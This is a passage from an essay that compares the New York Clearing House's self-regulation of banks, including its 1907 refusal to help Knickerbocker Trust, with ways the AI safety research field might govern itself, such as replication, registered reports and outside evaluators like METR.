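Yue and Ingram cite an estimate that membership cut a bank's rate of failure by 56 per cent, after adjusting for differences between members and non-members. The association issued certificates in eight episodes before 1907 and lost no money on them. Non-members also benefited from calmer markets. Under the association's regulation, Manhattan's banks as a whole failed less often than before, and no more often than under government regulation after 1914.

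The association had two advantages that AI safety lacks. It could stop a run by supplying the cash that frightened depositors wanted, whereas a laboratory facing a sceptical official needs the official's trust, which nobody can lend it. Other laboratories could lend it engineers or rerun its experiments, but that takes weeks. The association also provided a service that banks used every day, so expulsion hurt them. An AI safety association would have more power over its members if it gave them something comparable, such as computing time or early access to new models.

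Over time, the largest banks took control. They raised the minimum capital for admission tenfold, and membership fell from 90 per cent of Manhattan's banking organisations in 1853 to less than 40 per cent by 1907. Those outside included trust companies, which competed with banks for deposits while holding less cash. In 1903 the association demanded that trust companies that settled cheques through its members keep a 15 per cent cash reserve, and most of them left rather than comply.

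In October 1907, panic spread to the trust companies. The association helped three of its own members but refused a loan to the Knickerbocker Trust Company, the third largest in New York. Knickerbocker collapsed, and ten banks and trust companies in the area failed within four days. The crisis strengthened the case for public regulation, and the Federal Reserve took over in 1914.

Yue and colleagues estimate that the association's members had 2.5 times the odds of failing when the share of banking organisations outside it was 14 percentage points higher. This estimate is less certain than it looks because the study has 5,652 yearly observations of banks but only about sixty yearly values for the share outside, and Manhattan banking changed in many other ways over those sixty years. The events of 1907 still make the explanation plausible.

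The association was right to worry about the trust companies' low reserves, and lending to them would have put its members' money at risk. But keeping them out did not protect the members, because frightened depositors withdrew money from members too. Excluding strangers from its waters solves most of a fishing village's problem, but excluding careless laboratories from an association does not do the same for the careful ones if the aide still judges them all together.

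### What researchers already do

Science already has several institutions that do part of what Ostrom's communities did.

| Mechanism | What it does | Closest principle | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraction | A journal withdraws its support for a paper | Graduated sanctions, since journals also issue corrections and warnings | Many AI safety reports never appear in a journal |
| Registered reports | Reviewers approve a study's methods before anyone knows the results | Monitoring | Unsuitable for unexpected discoveries |
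| Replication teams | Other researchers repeat published experiments | Monitoring | Somebody has to pay, and authors may dispute the result |
| Conference ethics review | Reviewers examine papers that may cause harm | Rules that fit the work | Authors can publish a rejected paper elsewhere |

Registered reports best address the long delay before errors are discovered, because reviewers can require a missing control before the study is run. They also remove an incentive to exaggerate, since the journal has agreed to publish the study even if the result is dull. Ethics review mostly concerns harm to the public or to the people studied, so a paper could pass it and still damage other laboratories' reputations by exaggerating its findings.

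The most developed current example in AI safety is the access Anthropic has given METR, the nonprofit evaluator. METR's staff can see events as they happen instead of waiting years for proof. Their right to object publicly to redactions is an easy way to handle one kind of dispute. But other laboratories have no say in the terms, and METR has no graduated penalties to impose. So the arrangement monitors one company well but lacks the other rules that would make it self-governance by the field.

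### A large field with other employers

Ostrom's principles come mainly from small communities whose members depended on one resource. AI safety is a large field spread over several countries. Outside donors fund much of its work, and some of its researchers work for companies that compete with one another.

Cox and colleagues reviewed only community-managed resources, so they can't say how well the principles work in large systems. They think it plausible that proportional contributions, participation, dispute resolution and nested layers would still help. They don't list boundaries or monitoring, although clear boundaries around users and monitors accountable to those users were among the best-supported principles in the communities they reviewed.

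How much a community depends on a resource may matter more than size. Several studies in the review suggest that communities manage a resource less well once they can earn a living elsewhere. A safety researcher at an AI company will probably keep her salary if officials stop believing the field, and her employer might welcome the prospect of less regulation. A grant-funded group depends on its donors' opinion, which may be quite different from an official's. Independent evaluators have the most to lose, because their evaluations are of little use if nobody believes them.

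*Polycentric structure and informal norms* is more optimistic about outside money. It argues that political pressure and self-interested funders are likely to distort science only a little, as long as science keeps its many independent centres and informal norms. AI safety may not meet that condition. Transformer describes researchers, funders and companies that share offices and friends in a few cities, which suggests that the field has fewer independent centres than its size would imply. People who are this close can more easily notice when a colleague cuts corners, but they also find it harder to say so.

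Competition between employers is a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the New York banks cooperated despite being rivals. They did so because one bank's failure could ruin the others within days. AI companies rarely face such an immediate threat from one another's mistakes, so they have less reason to let a competitor inspect their records.

A dozen independent evaluators could start such an arrangement without the companies. They depend on being believed, and they are few enough to check one another's work. They could share the cost of replications in proportion to how much each publishes, and let anyone join who accepts the same checks. Unlike the Clearing House, which failed to help Knickerbocker, they would also have to offer some help to laboratories that stay outside, because the aide may not know which ones have joined.
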